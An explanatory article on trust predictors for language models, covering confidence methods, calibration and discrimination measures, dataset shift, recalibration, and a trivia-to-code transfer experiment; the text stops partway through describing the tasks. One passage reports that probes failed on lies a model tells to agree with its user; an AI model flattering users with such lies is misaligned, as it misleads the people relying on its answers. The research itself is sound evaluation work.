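# Do trust predictors validated on short factual questions work on code, multi-step reasoning, long factual text and adversarial prompts?

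## Trust predictors and how their quality is measured

A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of that text is false, and the false parts tend to read as smoothly as the true ones. A trust predictor is any method that outputs a probability that a given piece of model output is correct. People who run language models can use this probability to decide which outputs to accept and which to check. Researchers mostly call the subject uncertainty quantification or confidence estimation, and much of the work on "hallucination detection" is about the same problem.

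Researchers have built and tested most trust predictors on short factual questions, which can be answered in a few words. People want to use them on harder material: computer code, long chains of reasoning, paragraphs of factual prose, and prompts written to mislead the model. The short questions are the source task, on which a predictor was trained or validated, and the harder material is the target task. Whether good performance transfers from source to target has to be tested, which is difficult partly because "good performance" must first be defined.

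### One question from start to finish

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test set from OpenAI. One of its questions is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. Suppose a model answers "Wout Weghorst" and a trust predictor gives that answer a score of 0.84.

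Whoever runs the model now has to accept the answer or check it, and the right choice depends on the stakes. Suppose accepting a right answer is better than checking it by *g*, and accepting a wrong one is worse than checking it by *c*. Accepting is then the better choice on average when 0.84 × *g* is larger than 0.16 × *c*, or in general when the score is above *c*/(*g* + *c*). Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule in *The ACUTE Protocol*. If *g* and *c* are equal, the threshold is 0.5 and the Weghorst answer can be accepted. If *c* is nine times *g*, the threshold is 0.9 and somebody has to check the answer. The rule assumes that answers scored 0.84 are right 84 times in 100.

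During testing, a correctness function, meaning any rule that labels an output right or wrong, compares the answer with a reference answer. In SimpleQA, a second language model does this and grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst", that name is correct, even with the minutes of his goals added. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is an answer that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. Outside testing, there is usually no reference answer, which is why predictors are useful.

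### Where the score comes from

The cheapest score is the sequence probability, the probability that the model gave to the text it produced. A language model assigns each token a probability given everything before it, so for an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to a prompt $x$,

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}P(y_l\mid y_{<l},x).$$

Multiplying the probabilities of three tokens, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98, gives a score of 0.84. This needs no training and no second run of the model. But the model divides probability among "Weghorst", "Wout Weghorst" and "It was Wout Weghorst", so a low score may only mean that the answer can be worded in several ways. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) compared nearly thirty methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* and complained that many papers omit this baseline, even though it is often hard to beat when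 outputs are short.

Stated confidence is the percentage a model gives when the prompt asks for its best guess and how confident it is in that guess. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on any model that accepts text prompts, including those whose owners hide the token probabilities. The percentages tend to be too high. Wei and colleagues found that accuracy rose with stated confidence in the OpenAI models they tested, but stayed well below it.

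A third approach asks the model the same question many times, with random sampling, and measures how often the answers agree. If 70 of 100 answers name Weghorst, the score is 0.7. Wei and colleagues did this too, grouping identical strings together, and for one model, o1-preview, the frequency of the most common answer roughly matched its accuracy. Grouping by exact string works poorly because, as noted above, the same answer can be worded in different ways. A popular refinement called semantic entropy puts two answers in the same group when each implies the other, and then computes $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of probability in group $k$. A value of zero means that all the samples agree in meaning. Sampling takes a lot of compute, since every sample is another run of the model, and it cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*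 (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a maths question on which the sampled answers agree and are all wrong.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The prompt shows the model the question and its own proposed answer, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score is the probability that the model assigns to (A), whereas stated confidence is a percentage read from the model's text. With no worked examples in the prompt, the scores of their 52-billion-parameter model were close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Worked examples mainly improved calibration, and showing the model several of its other samples helped on short answers. But Vashurin and colleagues found that P(True) was in most cases no better than random with two models of 7 and 12 billion parameters. They suspect that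 the models were too small.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's hidden states as input. A hidden state is the vector the model computes at each layer for each token. In the simplest version, the probe's score is $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state, $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $w$ and $b$ are learned from marked answers. Subramani and colleagues first average the hidden states over all tokens of the answer. On multiple-choice exam questions, averaged over six models, their best probe had a calibration error of 0.07, compared with 0.17 for the model's raw probability. One of their baselines also reached 0.07, so part of that gain has little to do with hidden states. The probe scored higher, 0.83 to 0.79, on the paper's measure of how useful the scores are for decisions.

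Finally, one can train a second language model to predict whether the first model's answers are correct. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) call this a correctness model in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on about 10,000 marked answers from another model, and fine-tuned a second version on the pooled answers of eight models. They used a separate model because they had found that Qwen2.5-7B was better at predicting whether Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly than Llama-3.1-8B was itself. If a model had some private access to its own reliability, Llama should have been the better predictor. They attribute the result to Qwen having more of the relevant facts. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier compared two models of similar ability and found a small advantage for models predicting their own correctness, so the question remains open, but neither study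 found a large advantage.

### Predictors that never see the answer

Some predictors take only the question as input. The best known is P(IK), for "I know", which Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia. Xiao and colleagues also build an "answerless" variant of their correctness model, which estimates $P(c\mid q)$ instead of $P(c\mid q,r)$, where $c$ stands for "correct", $q$ for the question and $r$ for the response. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between confidence in a response and confidence in the model's capability on a query.

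If a model gets the Weghorst question right seven times out of ten, the best possible question-only score is 0.7, whether the model answers "Wout Weghorst" or "Virgil van Dijk". That score is useful for deciding whether to send the question to this model, but not for choosing between two answers. Semantic entropy has the same limitation, even though computing it involves reading answers. It measures the spread of all the answers to a question, so each one gets the same score.

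### Why trivia became the test bed

A trust predictor needs hundreds or thousands of marked answers for training and testing, and answers to short factual questions take almost no work to collect and mark. Each answer makes a single claim in a few words, so it is right or wrong as a whole, and a computer can mark it by comparing strings. For TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions from 2017, Vashurin and colleagues list 138,384 training questions, with reference answers that average 4.3 tokens. Kadavath and colleagues chose TriviaQA for the size of its training set, and put ten solved questions at the start of every prompt so that the model would answer in a form that string comparison could handle.

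By 2024 TriviaQA was too easy for the leading models to be a good test of trust predictors, which can only be tested on a model that makes errors. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, was designed to be harder. The writer of each question collected four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one response was wrong. GPT-4o got 38% right when the benchmark was released. Each question also had to have a single indisputable answer, so writers asked "which city" rather than "where". The answer could not change over time, and a second person had to reach it independently. From a further check on 1,000 questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the benchmark's questions were faulty. They also checked 300 of the automatic grader's marks and disagreed with two.

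SimpleQA is limited to short questions with one verifiable answer, and the paper leaves open whether a model that does well on these also writes accurate long answers.

### Four measures on ten answers

Suppose a predictor has scored ten answers, six of them right.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
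| Mark | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

These scores should have two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Scores are calibrated when they match the observed frequency of correct outputs, so 80% of the outputs scored 80% should be correct. They discriminate well when correct outputs score higher than incorrect ones, whatever the exact numbers.

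**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the scores into bins and averages the gap between mean score and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{mean score}_b\bigr|.$$

With five bins of width 0.2, the top bin holds A to D. Their mean score is 0.90 and three of the four are right, so the gap is 0.15. The gaps in the other bins, going down, are 0.30, 0, 0.30 and 0.10, and

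$$\mathrm{ECE}=0.4(0.15)+0.2(0.30)+0.2(0)+0.1(0.30)+0.1(0.10)=0.16.$$

Calibration error depends on how the answers are binned. The same scores give an error of 0.18 with five bins of two answers each and 0.04 with a single bin. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while others use bins of equal width, so it's worth checking which method each paper uses before comparing their results.

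**The Brier score** needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

In this example the Brier score is 0.17, and nearly half of the total comes from answer C, which scored 0.88 and was wrong. Lower is better, and poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise the score. But a Brier score means little without a baseline. A predictor that gives every answer the base rate, the overall share *b* of right answers, has a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*). That is 0.24 in this example and less than 0.05 for a model that is right 95% of the time, so a predictor can get a low Brier score on an accurate model without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Even so, a baseline can be hard to beat. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues,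 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 frontier models and found that several did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline despite reasonable accuracy, and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

**AUROC** is the chance that a random correct output scores above a random incorrect one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_{\text{right}}\,n_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\mathbf 1[p_i=p_j]\Bigr).$$

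Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. Two right answers, A and B, score above the wrong answer C, five score above G, and all six score above I and J. That puts 2 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 19 pairs in the correct order, so the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The two answers in a pair normally belong to different questions, so a predictor can do well just by telling easy questions from hard ones. The within-problem AUROC is stricter because it compares only answers to the same problem. Any predictor that uses only the question gets 0.5 on it.

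**The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR)** starts from what a user would do with the scores, namely throw out the lowest ones. Without J, the accuracy of the remaining answers rises from 0.60 to 0.67; without I and J, it is 0.75. Plotting the accuracy of the kept answers against the share rejected gives a curve, and PRR compares the area under it with the areas for random and for perfect rejection:

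$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{predictor}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{perfect}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

For the ten answers, the average heights of the three curves are 0.78, 0.60 and 0.89, giving a PRR of 0.62. Random rejection scores 0, perfect rejection scores 1, and a predictor that tends to reject the good answers scores below 0. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as with a translation or a summary. Some papers, including *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025), use only the first half of the curve, on the grounds that hardly anyone would reject more than half of a system's output.

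### Why calibration and discrimination both have to appear

Now swap the predictor for one that outputs 0.6 every time, because the model is right six times in ten. All ten answers land in one bin with a mean score of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.6, so the ECE is zero. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The predictor is perfectly calibrated and tells the user nothing about any single answer. Subramani and colleagues make this point with a model that is right half the time, and set beside it a predictor that gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. On the ten answers above, the three compare like this:

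| Predictor | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scores in the first table | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 if right, 0.25 if wrong | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1 |

Ranked by ECE alone, the useless predictor comes first and the flawless sorter comes last.

AUROC alone has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't detect poorly calibrated scores. Halving every score in the first table leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.79. But the highest score is now 0.48, so a user who requires a score of 0.5 would send all ten answers for checking. This fault is easier to repair, because recalibration would undo the halving. It uses a few marked examples to fit a simple increasing function from scores to probabilities, which preserves the order. Recalibration can't fix the constant predictor, because any function of a constant is another constant.

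Real predictors can also differ much more in calibration than in ranking. On TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B, Xiao and colleagues report an ECE of 0.155 and an AUROC of 0.839 for P(True) without training, against 0.023 and 0.895 for a correctness model that they trained on that model's answers. The trained predictor's ECE is almost seven times lower, but its AUROC is only moderately higher, and AUROC matters most for ranking answers for review. Of the 146 papers in the survey by Liang and colleagues that try to predict correctness, 81 report only ranking measures, so their readers cannot tell whether a score of 0.84 means roughly an 84% chance that the answer is correct.

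All four measures also depend on answers being marked correctly, and automatic marking makes mistakes even on trivia, though papers disagree about how often. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a check on 336 TriviaQA questions in which GPT-4o agreed with human markers 97% of the time. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) calls automatic marking fragile and reports a manual check of the responses to 199 of its 455 questions. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviewed 67 papers on the subject and found that 61 relied on automatic marking, but only 14 of those had compared it with human judgement.

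They then tested how marking errors affect the scores of seven predictors, using people's marks on 100 TriviaQA questions as the standard. The errors lowered the scores of good predictors most. With answers from Llama-3.1-8B, stated confidence was the best predictor, with an AUROC of 0.92, but even automatic markers that agreed well with people lowered this by 0.11 on average. Bad markers could reverse the ranking. For Qwen2.5-7B, the worst predictor was plain entropy over sampled answers, with an AUROC of 0.67, but the poorest markers raised this to about 0.96 and on average ranked the predictor between first and second. A hundred questions is a small sample for any one of these figures, but the best predictor also scored lower in most of the other combinations of model and question set that they tried.

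## Why success on short questions may not carry over

AUROC on TriviaQA measures how well a trust predictor performs on one model's answers to one kind of question, marked in one way. Moving to computer code or a page of biography changes the questions, the answers and the marking at once. If the predictor then fails, it matters which change caused the failure, because a few marked examples can fix some failures while others need a new predictor.

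*Shift Happens* (2021) gives the usual definitions of dataset shift, which is any change in the joint distribution of a classifier's inputs and labels. For a trust predictor, the label is "right" or "wrong", and the input is whatever the predictor reads, such as a question, an answer or a hidden state. Under prior probability shift, also called label shift, the share of right outputs changes, but right and wrong outputs each look as they did before. Under covariate shift, the inputs change, but any given input is as likely to be labelled right as before. An imperfect classifier can still get worse, because the new inputs may fall where it was already bad. Under concept shift, the same input has a different chance of being labelled right. With language models, the target outputs may also be much longer than the source outputs, and people may mark them by a different rule. Any of these five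 changes can make a trust predictor fail, and a move from trivia to code can involve several of them.

### A changed base rate

Suppose a model gets 70% of its trivia answers right but only 30% of its answers on the target task, and that the predictor's scores have the same distribution on both tasks for right answers, and likewise for wrong answers. The effect is easiest to see if the predictor gives only two possible scores and is tried on 1,000 outputs from each task.

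| Score | Source: right | Source: wrong | Source: accuracy | Target: right | Target: wrong | Target: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 540 | 60 | 90% | 231 | 140 | 62% |
| 0.40 | 160 | 240 | 40% | 69 | 560 | 11% |
| All | 700 | 300 | 70% | 300 | 700 | 30% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated on the source task. On the target task a score of 0.90 should read 0.62.

Bayes' rule gives the correction for any score. It is simplest in odds, where a probability $p$ becomes $p/(1-p)$, so that 0.90 is odds of 9. For a score $s$,

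$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid s)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s)}=\frac{P(s\mid\text{right})}{P(s\mid\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}.$$

The middle term is the likelihood ratio: how much more common this score is among right answers than among wrong ones. By assumption it is the same on both tasks. On the source task the odds are 9 and the base-rate odds are 7/3, so the likelihood ratio is 27/7, or about 3.9. On the target task the base-rate odds are 3/7, which gives

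$$\frac{27}{7}\times\frac{3}{7}=\frac{81}{49}\approx 1.65,\qquad \frac{1.65}{1+1.65}\approx 0.62.$$

The odds of being right shrink by the same factor, 9/49, at every other score. A user who wants to accept only outputs that are at least 90% likely to be right now has to set the threshold at 0.98. AUROC is 0.79 on both tasks, because the distribution of scores has not changed for either right or wrong outputs. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.29.

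Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the formula for classifiers in general, provided that only the population's base rate changes. Tasche (2013), in *The Law of Total Odds*, showed that a slightly weaker condition is enough. Each score must keep its likelihood ratio, but the two distributions of scores can change, and AUROC may change with them. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier needs the correction.

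Someone has to mark a sample of target outputs to recognise this failure. If only the base rate has changed, AUROC will be about the same as on the source task, and predicted and observed log-odds will differ by the same amount at every score (1.7 in the example). The average score is a poor substitute for marking. Tasche proves that this kind of average is biased whenever the base rate has changed, and in the example it is 0.59 on the target task, where accuracy is 0.30.

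The average score fell by only 11 points while accuracy fell by 40. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies eleven language models, gives the usual explanation that overconfidence grows when confidence falls less than accuracy. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy for twelve models on a standard set of tasks and a hard one. The gap was larger on the hard set for all twelve, by 12 to 40 percentage points. Claude went from slightly underconfident to 20 points overconfident. Harder tasks probably also changed the two distributions of scores, so a base-rate correction alone might not have closed those gaps.

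### Shortcuts that work only on the source task

Training rewards a predictor for using any feature that correlates with correctness in the training set, even one unrelated to why an answer is right. Question difficulty is the most obvious such feature. Suppose half the source questions are easy, with 90% of answers right, and half are hard, with 50% right. A predictor that outputs 0.9 for the easy questions and 0.5 for the hard ones has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.74, even though it ignores the answers. On a target task whose problems are all about equally hard, its AUROC is about 0.5.

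A model's confidence that it can answer a question seems to depend largely on the question's difficulty. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks. On the factual benchmarks, the yes-or-no replies mostly followed a single scale of difficulty shared by all the models, which differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. Once Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which all models agreed, the link between confidence and performance collapsed. One model's confidence predicted another model's performance about as well as its own. They found no shared scale for mathematics or scientific code, so models may lack a comparable sense of difficulty there. The study is limited evidence about predictors that read the answer, because the models judged their ability to answer rather than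 a particular answer.

Familiarity is another shortcut. Virgil van Dijk is a much more famous Dutch footballer than Wout Weghorst, so a model may associate him strongly with the Netherlands team and name him confidently even when the correct answer is Weghorst. To measure this effect, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) sorted questions by how often the names in the question and the answer occur together. When they occurred together more often, the model stated higher confidence and its ten sampled answers agreed more, even when those answers were wrong. Every detection method also got worse as the association grew stronger, and most were barely better than guessing for the most strongly associated names. An attacker could look for such cases.

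Length and phrasing work in the same way. On short questions, wrong answers tend to be longer, so a predictor can do better by giving long answers lower scores. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested for this effect in a confidence score taken from the answer's first token. The score's correlation with answer length was between −0.11 and −0.25. After controlling for correctness, the correlation nearly disappeared on PopQA but remained about −0.18 on TriviaQA for two of the models, although both datasets consist of short factual questions. On a coding task, the right program may be longer because it handles more cases, so a penalty for length could easily make the predictor less accurate. Sequence probability, as noted earlier, also depends on how an answer is phrased.

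A tester can detect a shortcut by building a second predictor that uses only the suspected information, such as the answer's length or the question without the answer. If it does nearly as well as the original on the source task, the original may contain little information beyond the shortcut. The within-problem AUROC directly checks for reliance on difficulty and topic. To check for reliance on length, a tester can use the partial correlation in *The First Token Knows* or compare answers of similar length.

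### A changed relation between hidden states and correctness

Training points a probe's weight vector $w$ from the hidden states of wrong answers towards those of right ones. If right and wrong programs differ along a direction at right angles to $w$, the probe gives both about the same score and its AUROC falls to 0.5, even though the hidden states still contain the information needed to tell them apart. If the direction from wrong programs to right ones is partly opposite to $w$, the AUROC falls below 0.5.

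That last case occurred in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), which trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on the same kind of statement with a "not" in it. From the fourth layer on, the probes were nearly perfect on the plain statements. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on the negated ones was close to 0, meaning that they mistook true statements for false ones and vice versa. Probes on middle layers worked on both kinds. Performance on the plain statements therefore didn't show which layers would transfer.

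Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how much the directions for different tasks differ. It is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven question sets. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of general-knowledge questions, had a similarity above 0.7 and worked on each other's data. Most other pairs were below 0.5, and the probes for biology and mathematics transferred badly. The word "orthogonal" in the title overstates the difference a little. In the 3,584 dimensions of these hidden states, two random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.4 means that the probes share something. Similarity also explained only about a third of the variation in how well probes transferred. Armstrong, Ayoobi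 and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found a cleaner separation in two small models, where the directions for science questions, for exam questions in biology and for TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, all had similarities below 0.15. In a third model, the directions partly overlapped.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that such findings do not rule out a direction common to all tasks. Their probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds, but failed on lies that a model tells to agree with its user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, so there was a common direction that training on a single domain had missed. They also found that two probes with a low cosine similarity can give nearly the same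 scores if they differ mainly along dimensions in which the hidden states hardly vary. When they weighted the dimensions by how much the test data varied along them, the $R^2$ for predicting transfer from similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.98.

The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, performance dropped substantially, but a probe trained on all seven performed nearly as well as probes made for each task. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues was also trained on examples from every domain. So a common direction can be found with examples from the target task, but it's much less clear that it can be found without them. Ying and colleagues also mostly used ready-made true and false statements, while Azizian and colleagues judged a model's own answers, as a trust predictor has to do.

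A tester can check for a changed relation by training a new probe on marked outputs from the target task. If the new probe works and the transferred one doesn't, the information is present, but not where the old probe reads it. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) draws the same conclusion from its own experiments. The same pattern can appear if the old probe relied on a shortcut, such as answer length or difficulty. To tell the two explanations apart, the tester can return to the source task and compare only answers of similar length and difficulty. If the old probe relied on those features, it will lose much of its AUROC there too.

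### A changed unit of judgement

A trivia answer makes one claim, but a proof has many steps and a biography makes many claims, and a single error may be enough to make the whole answer wrong. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, all ten are right with probability $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$. Under the same assumption, thirty claims that are each 90% reliable are all true with probability $0.9^{30}\approx 0.04$. So even if a predictor is perfectly calibrated on single claims, a reader who takes its 0.9 as the probability that the whole text is correct can be far too confident. Small calibration errors also compound. If the steps are really 93% reliable instead of 95%, the probability that all ten are right drops from 0.60 to 0.48.

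Errors in the same text are rarely independent, though. A model that knows little about a person will tend to get many facts about that person wrong. Suppose claims are 98% reliable for half the people and 82% reliable for the other half, so 90% reliable overall. All thirty claims are then true in 55% of the first group of biographies and almost none of the second. That is about 27% of all the biographies, compared with 4% if errors were independent. If errors always occurred together, the figure would be 90%. The chance that everything is right can also be lower than it would be with independent errors, if one error makes others less likely. For example, if no ten-step chain ever contained two errors, and each step were 95% reliable, only half the chains would be entirely right.

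Steps in an argument depend on one another. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right given that all the earlier steps were right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, and this calculation doesn't assume independence. The chance of a right final answer may be higher, because an argument with a harmless slip in it can still reach the right answer.

Marking the same sample twice, once claim by claim and once as whole outputs, will show whether this is the problem. If the scores are calibrated for single claims but their product doesn't match the share of outputs that are entirely correct, the problem is how the scores are combined.

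Sequence probability falls as answers get longer because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. With a typical token probability of 0.98, a five-token answer scores 0.90 and a 200-token answer scores 0.02, though both may be right. *Confidence over Time* (Mao, Venkat and colleagues, 2026) considers it unsuitable for long reasoning because of this bias. The bias hardly shows on trivia because nearly all the answers are short.

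The usual remedy is to average over tokens, for example by taking the $L$-th root of the probability of an answer with $L$ tokens. But averaging gives the tokens that matter less weight in longer answers. If a three-token answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.99 and the one that carries the fact has 0.10, the averaged score is 0.46, which is a clear warning. If the same doubtful token appears among 99 others at 0.99, the score is 0.97. Mao and colleagues also object that easily predicted filler words can dominate scores of this kind. A tester can look for either bias by checking whether the scores of right answers fall or rise with length alone.

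### A changed meaning of "correct"

The correctness function usually changes with the task. For code, it is normally a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check the results. For long text, it may be the share of claims that some source supports.

Two grading rules can disagree about the same answer. SimpleQA's grader rejects an answer that hedges between Weghorst and van Dijk, while a rule that only searches for the reference name would accept it. No single probability of being correct can be right under both rules. The gap can be wider for code, because a program may pass every test and still fail on an untested input, so predicting that it will pass the tests is not the same as predicting that it will work. Stacey and colleagues also found that the rule used to label the training data affected how well their probes performed on new data.

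Changing how answers are marked can also make a predictor look better than it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that AUROC is systematically wrong when the predictor and the correctness function share a bias. In a hypothetical example, half of all answers are short and half long, 70% of each are right, and the predictor simply gives short answers higher scores, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the correctness function makes no mistakes on short answers but rejects half of the right long ones, the measured AUROC rises to 0.68, and marking more answers in the same way will not lower it. The paper treats length as the most severe case but argues that any shared bias has this effect, and that others may be harder to notice.

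The check is simple if someone will pay for the marking. Researchers can keep the target outputs and their scores fixed, mark the outputs under both rules, and have people mark a sample. Any difference in AUROC or calibration between the two rules then comes from the rule alone.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

A common form of recalibration works on log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b,\qquad a>0.$$

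The shift $b$ corrects for a changed base rate. In the earlier example, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is $\log(9/49)$, or about −1.7. The factor $a$ corrects scores that are too extreme or not extreme enough, and adjusting it alone is called temperature scaling. The two corrections are separate. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) splits recalibration under label shift into a correction for the source task and a further one for the new base rate. Without the source correction, an existing error in log-odds carries over to the new base rate at full size (*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, 2025).

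If only the base rate has changed, the scores can be corrected without marked examples. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, start from the old base rate, correct the scores for it, take their average as the next estimate, and repeat until the estimate settles. They trained a classifier on artificial data with a base rate of 50%. When the true rate in the new data was 10%, the method estimated 14.7%, and when it was 90%, the method estimated 85.6%. An accompanying statistical test detected every change of base rate in all ten runs and raised no false alarms. But the data were constructed to meet the method's assumption that only the base rate changes. That assumption may not hold for code or long text, and the method will still return an estimate when it is false.

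Fitting the recalibration function on the source task doesn't help. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), a much-cited test on image classifiers, found that temperature scaling fitted on ordinary images gave a low ECE under small shifts but a much higher one as the shift grew. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted the temperature on clear satellite images and tested it on cloudy ones, and in one case the ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) attributes such results to difficulty, because the best recalibration function for an easy dataset is not the best one for a hard dataset.

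Given answers from the target task marked right or wrong, recalibration can remove even large overconfidence if it is uniform. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model trained to state its confidence on mathematics problems was overconfident by 52.4 points on NQOpen, a set of short factual questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was also 52.4 points, which is only possible if the model was overconfident in practically every confidence bin, so an increasing function could lower its scores. That function could not separate answers that share a score, however, and this model's confidence tended to cluster at a few extreme values.

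Each task in a mix needs its own calibration function. *Zuse* (2026), a report on a model for European languages, gives a low calibration error when all its test questions are pooled. The error was more than twice as large when computed for each source of questions and then averaged, because pooling had let overconfidence on quiz questions cancel underconfidence on grammar. Changing the language of a familiar task harmed calibration much less than changing the task.

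Recalibration can't fix length bias when a long right answer scores below a short wrong one, because no increasing function of the score can reverse their order. A function that also uses length might, but that would be a new predictor. When a text's score is the product of its claim scores, recalibrating against whole outputs can correct the general level of the scores, but not the ranking of texts whose errors cluster to different degrees. Recalibration can handle a stricter correctness function that rejects, say, one in five of the previously right outputs regardless of their scores, since accuracy at every score then falls by a fifth. If the function rejects outputs for faults the predictor wasn't trained to detect, the predictor needs new labels.

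A predictor that relied on shortcuts, or on hidden-state directions that change with the task, needs retraining on examples from the target task. A small number can be enough. Armstrong and colleagues found their directions from fifty marked questions, and a hundred did no better. But they had a correct answer and several wrong ones for every question, which free-form tasks don't supply. When they used a direction to judge single answers, the AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the model's own probabilities.

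## A predictor trained on trivia and tested on arithmetic, code and word problems

Much of the interest in transfer goes back to a 2022 experiment by Kadavath and colleagues. They trained a predictor, P(IK), only on trivia and tested it on four other kinds of task, then trained a second one on a broader mix. P(IK) estimates, from the question alone, the probability that a model will answer correctly.

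### Thirty answers per question

To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues first estimated how often the model answered each TriviaQA question correctly. They sampled 30 answers per question at temperature 1, drawing each token according to the model's own probabilities, and marked the answers by string comparison. The predictor should output the fraction of answers that were correct. This fraction is called a soft label, as opposed to a hard label of right or wrong.

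They then added a value head to the language model. This is an extra output that gives one probability, separate from the usual probabilities for the next token, and they read it at the last token of the question. They approximated the soft labels with many hard ones. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the question went into the training set 20 times marked "I know" and 10 times marked "I don't know". For a predicted probability $p$, the training loss on that question is

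$$-20\log p-10\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=2/3$, the share of right answers. Training changed the weights of the whole language model as well as the head, so P(IK) is a heavier intervention than the probes described earlier, which leave the model as it is.

The share of right answers doesn't always measure knowledge. The paper credits Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four.

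The four other tasks differ from trivia in different ways:

- **Arithmetic.** A program generated sums of 19 kinds, from 4 plus 9 to 622 × 363 − 596.
- **LAMBADA.** The model supplies the missing last word of a short passage from a story.
- **Python functions.** The model sees the start of a program file and a description of a function, and has to write the function so that it passes a test. The researchers collected 8,000 functions from GitHub and kept 2,000 of them for testing.
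- **GSM8K.** This is a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps, as Skuse explains in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. The model writes out its reasoning, but only the final number counts.

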